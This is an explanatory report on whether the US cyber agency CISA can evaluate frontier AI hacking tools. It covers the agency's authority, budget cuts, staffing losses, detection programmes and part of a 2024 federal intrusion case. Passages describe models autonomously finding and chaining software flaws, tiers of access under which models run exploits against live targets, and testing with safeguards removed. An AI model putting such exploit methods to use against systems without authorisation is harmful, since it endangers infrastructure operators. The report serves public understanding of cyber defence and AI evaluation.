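# Can national cyber agencies such as CISA test the frontier AI tools they must defend against?

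## What CISA does and why frontier AI matters to it

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber-defence agency of the United States and part of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps defend the networks of federal civilian agencies and advises the mostly private companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking, telecoms and other services whose failure would harm the country. That job changed in 2026, when frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, became able to find and attack software flaws with very little human help. Their developers began choosing who could use the versions that do this best. To measure what such a model can do, or use it to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does, a cyber agency needs money, skilled staff, equipment and, usually, the developer's agreement.

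### Whom CISA can order and whom it can only advise

The U.S. Congress created CISA in November 2018 by passing the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, which turned an existing Homeland Security directorate into an agency with its own director. The act requires the director to carry out the department's duty to secure federal information systems. The director must also give technical help to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, but only "upon request". After an incident, this can include assisting the victim, looking for others exposed to the same flaw, and working out how a failure might spread through a region or an industry. These duties don't give the director power to make a private operator fix its systems.

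CISA can require certain federal civilian agencies to act by issuing binding operational directives and emergency directives, according to its *Cybersecurity Directives* page. The relevant section of the U.S. Code exempts national security systems. A June 2026 directive, for example, gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, ExecutiveGov reported. These are flaws on exposed systems that attackers are already exploiting, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control.

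A state government or a power company can ignore the same directive. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, adding that the agency encourages everyone else to treat its directives as best practice. As a partial exception, Congress gave CISA authority to require reports of cyber incidents, as GovCIO Media's *CISA Mandates Federal Agencies Account For Assets On Networks* noted, but those reports come after a break-in. To help prevent break-ins, CISA mostly warns people. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a hearing that CISA identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and sent staff to brief states, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

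### The other agencies involved

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, also secures the classified and military networks that CISA's directives don't cover. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a White House office that Congress set up in 2021 to advise the president and coordinate cyber policy. Kirsten Davies became its acting head in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. The Treasury is the federal department that works with banks on their security.

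A different body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is responsible for measuring AI models. It changed its name in autumn 2026, and NIST, the standards institute that houses it, now titles its official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, including hacking. It is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and was not regularly publishing research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

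Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has about eight times that budget according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. It has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, according to The Decoder. It has also written guidance for defenders with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's closest equivalent to CISA. The NCSC is part of Britain's signals-intelligence service and advises government and industry on cyber defence.

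### How a model finds a flaw and uses it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take scarce human expertise. In April 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic described a routine that needs much less of it, built on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, prompted the model with a single paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. The model looks for possible flaws in the code, runs the program to check them, adds debugging tools where the result is unclear, and tries again. It finishes by reporting either no bug or a bug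 with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it.

For a large project, the team first had the model rank the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. The team then ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file. A final copy read the bug reports and discarded the trivial ones.

One of the bugs, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, illustrates the reasoning involved. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and the flaw was in its handling of TCP, the protocol that numbers the data two computers exchange so that the sender can resend whatever goes missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, the stretches of data that the other computer has not yet confirmed, and updates it as confirmations arrive. The code checked that the end of a confirmed range was plausible but didn't check the start, an omission that was harmless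 on its own. But the sequence numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around, and OpenBSD compared two of them, a and b, by testing whether a − b was negative. That test works only if they are within 2^31 of each other. If an attacker placed the start of the range roughly 2^31 away, the subtraction overflowed, and the start counted as both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. The system then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the now empty list, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way.

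A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen more findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

Mythos Preview can do worse than crash a machine. It also combined several flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The people testing the model worried most about this ability to turn separate flaws into a complete chain of attack, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) single out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic's previous best model could find vulnerabilities but hardly ever turned them into working exploits on its own. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had one in the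 morning.

Anthropic did not train the model specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute these abilities to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. Attackers and defenders need the same work done until a flaw is confirmed. Defenders can also use a finished exploit to prove that a flaw is serious and, later, that a patch has closed it. A developer therefore learns little from a request about the person who made it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a conscientious maintainer or from someone preparing a break-in.

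It is an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, as happened with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The team concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The forecast comes from the company that sells Mythos Preview, and the comparison with fuzzers is loose, because a fuzzer stops at the crash, while the model can go on to write the exploit.

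### Why developers restricted access

Anthropic responded by keeping the model off general release to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. CISA was not among the recipients. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the omission, the NSA was already using the model, CAISI was reportedly testing it, and ONCD's director and the Treasury were negotiating over access.

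In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). A full release still had to wait for safeguards that could stop attackers without also stopping defenders. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not built such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. But a week after the expansion, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for wider release that blocks or limits work in the riskiest areas.

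OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme earlier, as a pilot in February 2026. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it extended the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and offered the most closely vetted a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic had picked its partners, whereas OpenAI asked people to apply and prove who they were. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

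That contrast has faded. Since October, Anthropic has also let security teams apply for one of three tiers of access, and has moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Both companies still decide whom to approve, which is why Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new centre of power in the industry.

As of December 2026, the strongest model for cyber work appears to be Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. The public Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with added safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page puts Mythos well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of simulated attacks, but each lab ran its own set of tasks, so the size of the gap means little. The GPT-6 family is the nearest rival. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls Critical. OpenAI's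 *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, with stronger protections against misuse.

### Three things that testing can mean

Officials who talk about "testing" an AI tool may mean any of three jobs, which require different access and different people. In a hypothetical case, a small water utility lets its engineers log in from home to adjust pumps and valves, using remote-access software bought from a vendor.

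*Capability evaluation* measures the model. An evaluator builds a simulated network with similar remote-access software, tells the model to break in, and records how often it succeeds and how far it gets. The utility need not be involved. CISA would learn whether an unskilled attacker using the model could get through, and therefore how strongly to warn every utility with a similar set-up. This would help CISA set priorities, but it would not show whether this utility has a flaw or fix its equipment. When UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview in April, it found the model better at attacks than any earlier model but unable to break into hardened networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

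The evaluator needs the model early, preferably before release, and with its safeguards turned down, because otherwise the test mostly measures refusals. The distortion could be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports figures from August in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training in security work and fewer refusals, completed 95%. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or absent safeguards to avoid this problem. Evaluators also need staff who can build realistic test networks and get the best performance out of a model. CISA does not have to employ them itself, because another agency can run the evaluation and share the result.

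*Defensive scanning* runs the model on the remote-access software to look for flaws. The result is a specific finding, such as a flaw in the login routine, with a demonstration and perhaps a suggested patch. A second-hand report on the model's abilities is no substitute for running it on this particular software. A middle level of access is often enough. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier, which the company recommends to most defenders, covers vulnerability discovery, code review and checking patches.

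The utility bought the program and doesn't have its source code. Some models can get around this by analysing the compiled program directly, a feature OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Staff must then check that each finding is real. This is easy when a bug corrupts memory, because automatic tools catch that, but it tends to be harder when the mistake is in the logic that decides who may log in. The vendor still has to write the patch. CISA could scan for the utility only if the utility asked.

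*Detection testing* checks whether the defenders notice an attack and stop it. The agency runs an AI-driven attack against the utility's network. The model might log in with a stolen password and look for a route to the pump controls, while the agency watches whether an alarm goes off and whether the staff cut the connection in time. Even a perfect scan for software flaws would not show this, because a stolen password works on software that has no flaws. Security teams would call most of this red teaming or penetration testing.

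CISA needs the most permissive models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed in May. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit for a published flaw, but the trusted-access version wrote one. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber ran that exploit against a live target, which the other two refused to do.

The agency also needs the network owner's permission, people who can keep an automated attacker within bounds, and others who can read the logs afterwards. OpenAI advises customers to run such models away from sensitive production systems, which is sensible when the system supplies a town with water. But a copy of the network costs money to build, and a test on the copy doesn't show whether the night shift would notice an attack on the real one.

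## CISA's money and staff

Each kind of testing takes skilled people, and CISA has far fewer people than it had at the start of 2025. About a third of its staff left in little more than a year, many because the administration encouraged them to go. By late 2026 the administration was trying to hire several hundred replacements.

### Who decides the budget

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. Months earlier, the president sends Congress a budget request, which is only a proposal. CISA gets its annual money when Congress passes an appropriations act for the whole Department of Homeland Security (DHS). If the year starts without one, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily keeps funding at roughly the previous year's level. If it passes neither, funding lapses and the agency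 partly shuts down. Staff whose work protects life or property keep working, usually without pay until the shutdown ends, and the rest stay at home.

In May 2025 the administration proposed cutting CISA's fiscal 2026 budget by $491 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration proposes $491M cut to CISA in 2026 budget plan* (2025). A House subcommittee voted for a 4.6% cut instead of the administration's 16%, MeriTalk reported. Congress had not passed an appropriations act by October, and the first of two long shutdowns began. In January 2026 House and Senate negotiators agreed on a bill that included money for CISA to fill "critical" positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). But the same bill funded immigration enforcement, which some Democrats wanted to restrict further. DHS funding lapsed again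 on 14 February, and this second shutdown lasted until 30 April, a record according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. The dispute was about immigration enforcement, but it affected CISA because CISA is part of DHS.

The act that ended the shutdown gave CISA $2.605 billion, with five months of the fiscal year left. The president had asked for $2.378 billion, down from $2.873 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Congress made roughly half the cut the administration wanted.

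### Three ways of counting staff

Published figures for CISA's workforce often differ because they measure different things. A funded position, also called an authorised position, is a job with money budgeted for it, even if it is vacant. A full-time equivalent is one year of full-time work, so a full-time employee who joins halfway through the year counts as half. Headcount is the number of people on the payroll on a given day, and it will be lower than the number of funded positions when many jobs are vacant.

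| | People on the payroll | Funded positions | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 3,395 | 3,732 | 3,294 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 3,178 | 3,732 | 3,294 |
| President's request for fiscal 2026 | – | 2,649 | 2,324 |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 | – | – |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | – | 2,865 | 2,528 |

Most of these figures come from the Congressional Research Service, which took the payroll counts from federal personnel data for the end of each fiscal year. The figures for the fiscal 2026 request come from two news reports that describe the same proposal but give different numbers. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) gives a cut from 3,732 to 2,649 positions, while Defense One (2025) gives a cut from 3,292 to 2,324 employees. Defense One's figures almost certainly count full-time equivalents.

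CISA's own headcount in January 2026 was 2,389, down 28% from roughly 3,300 a year earlier. Comparing the 2026 headcount with the agency's 3,732 positions exaggerates the loss, giving a fall of 36%, because it mixes staff with positions.

### Who left, and when

In April 2025 CISA was planning to cut about 1,300 people, including contractors, according to a source quoted in Temple-Raston and Smalley's *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (2025). DHS was already offering staff early retirement and lump sums of up to $25,000 to leave voluntarily. Roughly 1,000 people had left by June, including nearly all the senior officials. About 600 of the 1,000 took a second buyout offer. By the end of the year, some remaining staff had reportedly moved to immigration enforcement work. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* compiles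 these details from Axios reports. A former senior official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people, "we are undoubtedly doing less".

The federal personnel data show the fall happening much later. CISA had 3,178 people at the end of September 2025, only 217 fewer than a year before, and then lost 893 over the next six months. The most likely explanation is that many people who took a buyout stopped working in the spring but stayed on the payroll for months. If so, the data considerably overstate how many people were working at CISA in the summer of 2025.

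The administration also dismissed probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. They included members of CISA's red teams, according to Bhakta (2026), in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. The agency would want these people for detection testing.

More staff left during the second shutdown, which lasted 76 days. Many DHS employees went unpaid for about the first six weeks, until the department began paying them from a $10 billion border-support fund. Acting director Nick Andersen told Congress in March that CISA had shrunk further since January but gave no number, MeriTalk reported. The personnel data show that CISA had 2,285 employees at the end of March, about a third fewer than the 3,395 it had in September 2024.

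By then, CISA's staff had already shrunk to about the size the president had proposed for fiscal 2026, though Congress had not yet voted on the final bill. Congress later provided $227 million more than he had requested, which could pay for new staff but couldn't bring back those who had left.

### Two figures for the same cut

The administration sent Congress its fiscal 2027 request on 3 April 2026, during the shutdown. Some reports put the proposed cut to CISA at $707 million and others at $386 million. The larger figure comes from the list of program cuts in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the president's budget. The smaller comes from CISA's budget justification, which, like DHS's *Homeland Security Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Overview*, shows CISA's total falling from $2,873.0 million to $2,487.2 million.

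CyberScoop suggested at the time that the two documents might be comparing the request with different years. That explanation doesn't fit the totals well, because adding $707 million to the request gives $3.19 billion, more than Congress gave CISA in either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026.

A transfer of work explains the gap much better. The request would move most of the DHS office that deals with weapons of mass destruction into CISA, along with $325.1 million. Without that money, CISA would have $2,162.1 million for the work it already does, $710.9 million less than before. The major cuts that DHS lists for CISA total $705.8 million. Neither sum is exactly $707 million, and neither document reconciles the $707 million and $386 million figures, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. The $386 million is the change in CISA's total budget, while the $707 million is roughly the cut to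 its existing work, which would lose about a quarter of its funding.

CyberScoop found a third figure, $361 million, in another budget document. It is probably the cut to CISA's operations account alone, which DHS puts at $360.5 million.

All of these figures compare the request with the stopgap level, because Congress had not yet passed the fiscal 2026 act. The request is only $118 million below what Congress later provided. But that act had already split the weapons office among parts of DHS other than CISA. If the weapons money is again excluded, the cut to CISA's existing work would be about $443 million, or 17%.

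Most of the reduction, $599.7 million, is listed under "Efficiencies and Optimization". It covers contracts, vacant positions, a significant reduction in regional operations, and several offices that DHS would close. The division that runs CISA's partnerships with industry and foreign governments would lose 120 of its 145 positions, MeriTalk reported. The request would also shrink the agency's nationwide force of security advisers and cut training for infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Advisers and training are much of what CISA can offer a small water utility, because it can't order the utility to do anything.

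The request protects some technical work. It sets aside $1.4 billion and 954 full-time equivalents for cybersecurity, and adds $20.4 million for tools to defend CISA's own systems. It would not force large layoffs overall, because it would fund 2,865 positions, far more than the number of people CISA had in March. Its main effect on staffing would be to stop CISA from filling many vacated jobs.

On 11 June the House Appropriations Committee approved its own version by 34 votes to 27, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. It would give CISA $2.4 billion, including $31 million to hire for mission-critical positions, and would redirect $100 million from earlier appropriations to the agency's core work, according to the committee's summary, *Homeland Security Appropriations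 Bill, 2027*. Committee Democrats objected in *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) that this was a cut of more than $250 million. The House total is even lower than the president's, but the summary mentions no weapons work under CISA, so the House bill may well leave more for cyber defence than the $2.16 billion in the request.

### Four names for the top job

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly stepped down in January 2025. Sean Plankey, President Trump's first choice to succeed her, waited more than a year for confirmation before withdrawing in April 2026. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had held up his nomination because he wanted CISA to release a document on security flaws in the telephone system.

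In the meantime, Madhu Gottumukkala, who arrived as deputy director in May 2025, ran the agency until DHS moved him to another post in February 2026, ExecutiveGov reported. Andersen, until then CISA's head of cybersecurity, became acting director around the start of the second shutdown. Leadership below the director also kept changing. In June, a senior official left for ONCD, the White House cyber office, which led to internal reassignments, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*.

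Andersen seems to have steadied CISA. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, offered to support his nomination. Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, credited Andersen with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". But the law allows an acting director only 210 days unless the president nominates someone, and by early November Andersen's time was running out. Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that nobody at the White House wanted to mention CISA to the president. Montgomery also said the vacancy mattered because a confirmed director has more influence when agencies compete for the White House's attention. Agencies also compete for access to restricted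 AI models.

Later that month Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. LoSapio has worked at Palantir since 2013 and built its security organisation to withstand attacks by foreign states.

### Hiring people back

CISA began rebuilding its staff in June 2026 with a plan to hire 329 people for jobs it called mission-critical. Andersen expected to make about 180 offers by the end of the month, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) describes the 329 hires as an initial plan, while Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was already talking of hiring roughly 600.

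Mullin repeated that number to a House subcommittee on 25 June, MeriTalk reported. He said that rebuilding would take about 12 months, possibly longer, and that he didn't intend to restore every position. His department's budget request, which the subcommittee was considering, would have eliminated 867 positions. Five days later, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, also sounded open to adding staff, according to CyberScoop.

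By 9 September CISA had screened and hired about 250 people who were still waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, and was exempt from the usual hiring limits. Many of the 200 had presumably been waiting for clearance in September.

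If CISA hires 600 people and nobody else leaves, its staff will grow from 2,389 in January 2026 to 2,989, about 300 fewer than in January 2025. Starting from the lower March count, it would reach 2,885. Some people will leave, however, and if one in twenty does so over a year, about 120 of the new hires will only replace them.

Some evidence suggests that this has already happened. MeriTalk reported that speakers at a congressional hearing on 19 November said CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. That implies a workforce of a little over 2,300, hardly more than in March. If CISA had added 200 people since March and lost none, it would have had almost 2,500. Either the speakers were using an old count or departures had cancelled out most of the hiring. The White House did not give a total, which would have settled the question.

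Money may also become a problem. A workforce of either 2,989 or 2,885 would exceed the 2,865 positions in the fiscal 2027 request that the administration sent to Congress in April, and that request also has to cover staff for the weapons office. DHS budgets $24.4 million for 137 full-time equivalents in critical positions, or about $178,000 each. At that rate, 600 people would cost about $107 million a year, and the $31 million in the House bill would pay for around 175. CISA might find the rest of the money by cutting contracts or other programmes.

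The new recruits may also lack the skills that testing requires. Andersen said in June that the president's new executive order on AI would change the minimum skills CISA needs from its employees. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, has warned that experienced people will be hard to win back after officials publicly criticised the agency and pushed staff out.

### The case for a smaller agency

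One reason the administration gives for shrinking CISA is that the agency had drifted from its core mission, which the Office of Management and Budget defines as defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure. Another is that some of the agency's offices, such as certain school safety programmes, repeat work that states or other federal agencies already do.

The third and angriest is censorship. The budget office wrote that CISA "was more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". It accused the agency of using its misinformation work and its offices for dealing with outside groups to target the president, and Americans for lawful speech. The grievance goes back to 2020, when Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, for publicly rejecting the claim that the election had been stolen. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs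 the Senate committee that oversees CISA, has said he would like to abolish the agency.

The complaint about censorship could justify only a small part of the proposed savings. The election security programme accounts for $39.6 million and the partnerships division for a little over $50 million, together about 13% of the major cuts. Duplication and waste would have to justify most of the rest, and the budget gives few details. Aaron Colclough of Suzu Labs, a security company, complained that "nothing maps dollars to line items". He saw the request as a high opening bid, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*.

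Republicans in Congress have accepted part of the argument for cuts. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 also cuts contracts and positions that the committee considers redundant. But members of both parties objected to the size of the first round of cuts, and Federal News Network reported that both were still worried about a weakened CISA in June 2026. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that "starving CISA of personnel, resources and leadership" puts national defence at risk. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, said that many experienced career staff had left. The administration has in effect conceded much of this with its hiring drive, though the White House still maintains that the restructuring has refocused the agency.

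The argument is hard to judge because no one can say which abilities CISA lost with its staff. In August 2026, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out what CISA can no longer do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). The five members who made the request sit on the Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA, yet they said Congress didn't know enough about the changes (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). Payroll figures don't show which skills remain, since an agency of 2,285 people might still have a dozen who could safely run an AI-driven attack on a utility's network, or none.

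## How CISA detects intrusions and where it falls short

CISA learns of network break-ins from six sources: sensors on federal internet traffic, an inventory of agencies' equipment, security software on individual machines, its own hunting teams, staged attacks by its red teams, and reports from companies. Staff losses hurt some of these much more than others, because traffic sensors can keep recording unattended while hunting for intruders requires people.

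### Sensors on federal traffic

EINSTEIN, the oldest of these systems, sits at the gateways between civilian agencies' networks and the internet. CISA's *EINSTEIN* page compares the first version, from 2003, to a camera that records the cars entering and leaving a government site. The system logs which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. Analysts can look for unusual changes in traffic and, after a break-in, search the records to see whether the attacker's address contacted any other agency.

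The second version, from 2008, compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns that experts have already linked to attacks. It produces about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, and CISA's staff assess each one and contact the affected agency if it looks like a real compromise. At one minute each, this would take more than 60 eight-hour shifts a day, so software presumably groups or dismisses most alerts first. CISA has retired a third version, which used classified information to block hostile traffic, and the remaining two only raise alerts.

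EINSTEIN's main weakness is that its signatures cover only attacks someone has seen before. Encryption is another problem, which a statement at a 2023 U.S. congressional hearing listed among the system's long-standing limitations. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password over an encrypted connection looks much like an employee working from home. Once inside, the intruder can move between machines without crossing a gateway again.

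CISA has been moving the analysis of this data to a newer programme, the Cyber Analytic and Data System (CADS), while leaving the sensors in the old one (Federal News Network, 2023). CADS combines data from different sources so analysts can search it in one place. All of this depends first on money for equipment and computing, then on staff to check the alerts. Trust matters less, because agencies already route their traffic through the gateways.

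### Inside the agencies' networks

The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme (CDM), which DHS set up in 2012, covers the agency networks behind the gateways. Automated tools list the devices and software on an agency's network and send the list to a collection point, which compares each device's settings with the required ones. The results go to a dashboard at the agency, and CISA can query all the agencies' dashboards from a federal one. When a dangerous flaw becomes public, an analyst can look up which agencies run the affected software. CDM mainly helps agencies find weak spots before an attacker does, though it also helps them respond to incidents.

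The best independent evidence on CDM is GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), an audit that surveyed 23 large civilian agencies. Officials at 22 of them said the programme had helped reduce their exposure to attack. But 21 had not fully set up the parts that cover network security and data protection, and several blamed a lack of guidance from CISA. Twenty reported problems with the data, and 16 had trouble with their hardware inventories, such as devices listed twice. An analyst who relies on a faulty inventory to find systems affected by a flaw may miss a vulnerable server.

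CDM depends most on money. At the time of the 2023 hearing, CISA paid for an agency's tools for two years, after which the agency had to pay. Fifteen of the 23 agencies told GAO that they had difficulty with running costs.

Endpoint detection and response software runs on individual machines, such as laptops and servers. It records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact, and it can cut a suspicious machine off from the network. These records are the most detailed evidence CISA can get, and the software can collect them even when network traffic is encrypted, but only from machines where it is installed.

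CISA gets its best view of federal machines from this software, but individual agencies usually own it and must give CISA permission to look at the data. CISA created the Persistent Access Capability to give its analysts a standing connection. By March 2025, five of the 23 agencies had fully joined and another five had partly joined. DHS told GAO that CISA had no authority to make the others join, and planned to offer the connection to all willing agencies by the end of January 2026.

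In *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, Gottumukkala (2026), one of CISA's leaders, has since told a House committee that CISA had expanded its endpoint software, giving analysts "near real-time visibility". The testimony does not state how many agencies have the software, so it's hard to know how much of the gap CISA has closed.

### Hunting teams and red teams

Threat hunters assume that an intruder has already got past the alarms. They search logs and endpoint records for behaviour that no single alert would catch, such as an administrator's account suddenly connecting to machines it has never used. The work depends on a few skilled people who know what normal activity looks like on a particular network. It also depends on the records, so if an agency deletes its logs after a month, hunters can't reconstruct older activity.

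The defence authorization act for fiscal 2021 lets CISA hunt for intruders on federal civilian agencies' systems without their permission or advance notice. To hunt on a private company's network, it needs the company's permission. Even on federal networks, the act doesn't give CISA a standing connection to agencies' endpoint software, and CISA can't require one. A team that arrives without that connection may have to spend its first days getting access.

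CISA's red teams test whether federal agencies can detect intrusions. In a SILENTSHIELD assessment, the red team attacks an agency without warning, imitates a foreign state's methods over a long period, and measures how long it can stay inside. In an assessment that began in early 2023, the team took control of a civilian agency's domain, the central system that manages its accounts, and reached sensitive servers that had no noticeable extra protection. It also used a compromised partner organisation to break into another partner's network, according to SecurityWeek. The agency's security staff had not noticed the intrusion when CISA told them about it after five months.

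CISA also runs red-team assessments for private operators, but only on request. One infrastructure organisation requested the exercise described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024). A red team doesn't look for real intruders, and it can test only a few organisations. But unlike the other sources, it can provide a known start date for an intrusion, so CISA can measure how long the defenders took to notice it.

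### What private operators tell CISA

Outside the federal government, CISA has few sensors of its own. Its CyberSentry programme puts intrusion detectors on the networks of infrastructure companies that agree to take part. Otherwise, it learns about intrusions mostly from victims, security firms and foreign partners. A company might send a sample of malicious software or the address the software contacted. An analyst then checks whether other victims have reported the same thing and, if so, warns anyone else who might be attacked.

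CISA's 2025 warning about Brickstorm, a malicious program it linked to Chinese state hackers, shows how much a few reports can reveal. CISA and its partners based their analysis on eight samples from organisations the hackers had targeted, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say*. But companies can't report intrusions they haven't noticed, and at one company the intruders had access from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025, about 17 months.

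Companies also need a reason to report. They worry about lawsuits, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave them some legal protection. In October 2025, Sean Cairncross, then the head of ONCD, called for a long-term renewal of the act, but he thought companies would respond even better to evidence that the government used their information (reported in FedTech, *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats*, 2025).

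Departures from CISA weakened these relationships. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. In March 2025, DHS also closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum that let companies and officials discuss security problems in private. By September 2026, CISA was setting up a new structure for working with industry, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

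The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act would make CISA less dependent on goodwill. It requires many infrastructure companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has probably occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But companies don't have to comply until CISA issues a final rule, which it was still finishing in September 2026. Even then, CISA would need analysts to read and connect the reports. Companies also wouldn't have to report an incident until they knew something was wrong, so the rule wouldn't help a victim like the Brickstorm company during those 17 months.

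### Twenty days inside a federal agency

A break-in at a large civilian agency in July 2024 shows how well these sources work together. CISA published a detailed account in 2025 without naming the agency.

On 11 July, the attackers broke into one of the agency's public servers through a critical flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps and geographic data. The flaw, which GeoServer's developers had disclosed on 30 June, let outsiders run commands on the server without logging in. The attackers downloaded tools, left hidden ways to get back in, and began to map the internal network. They later moved to a web server and then to a database server, mostly by guessing passwords.

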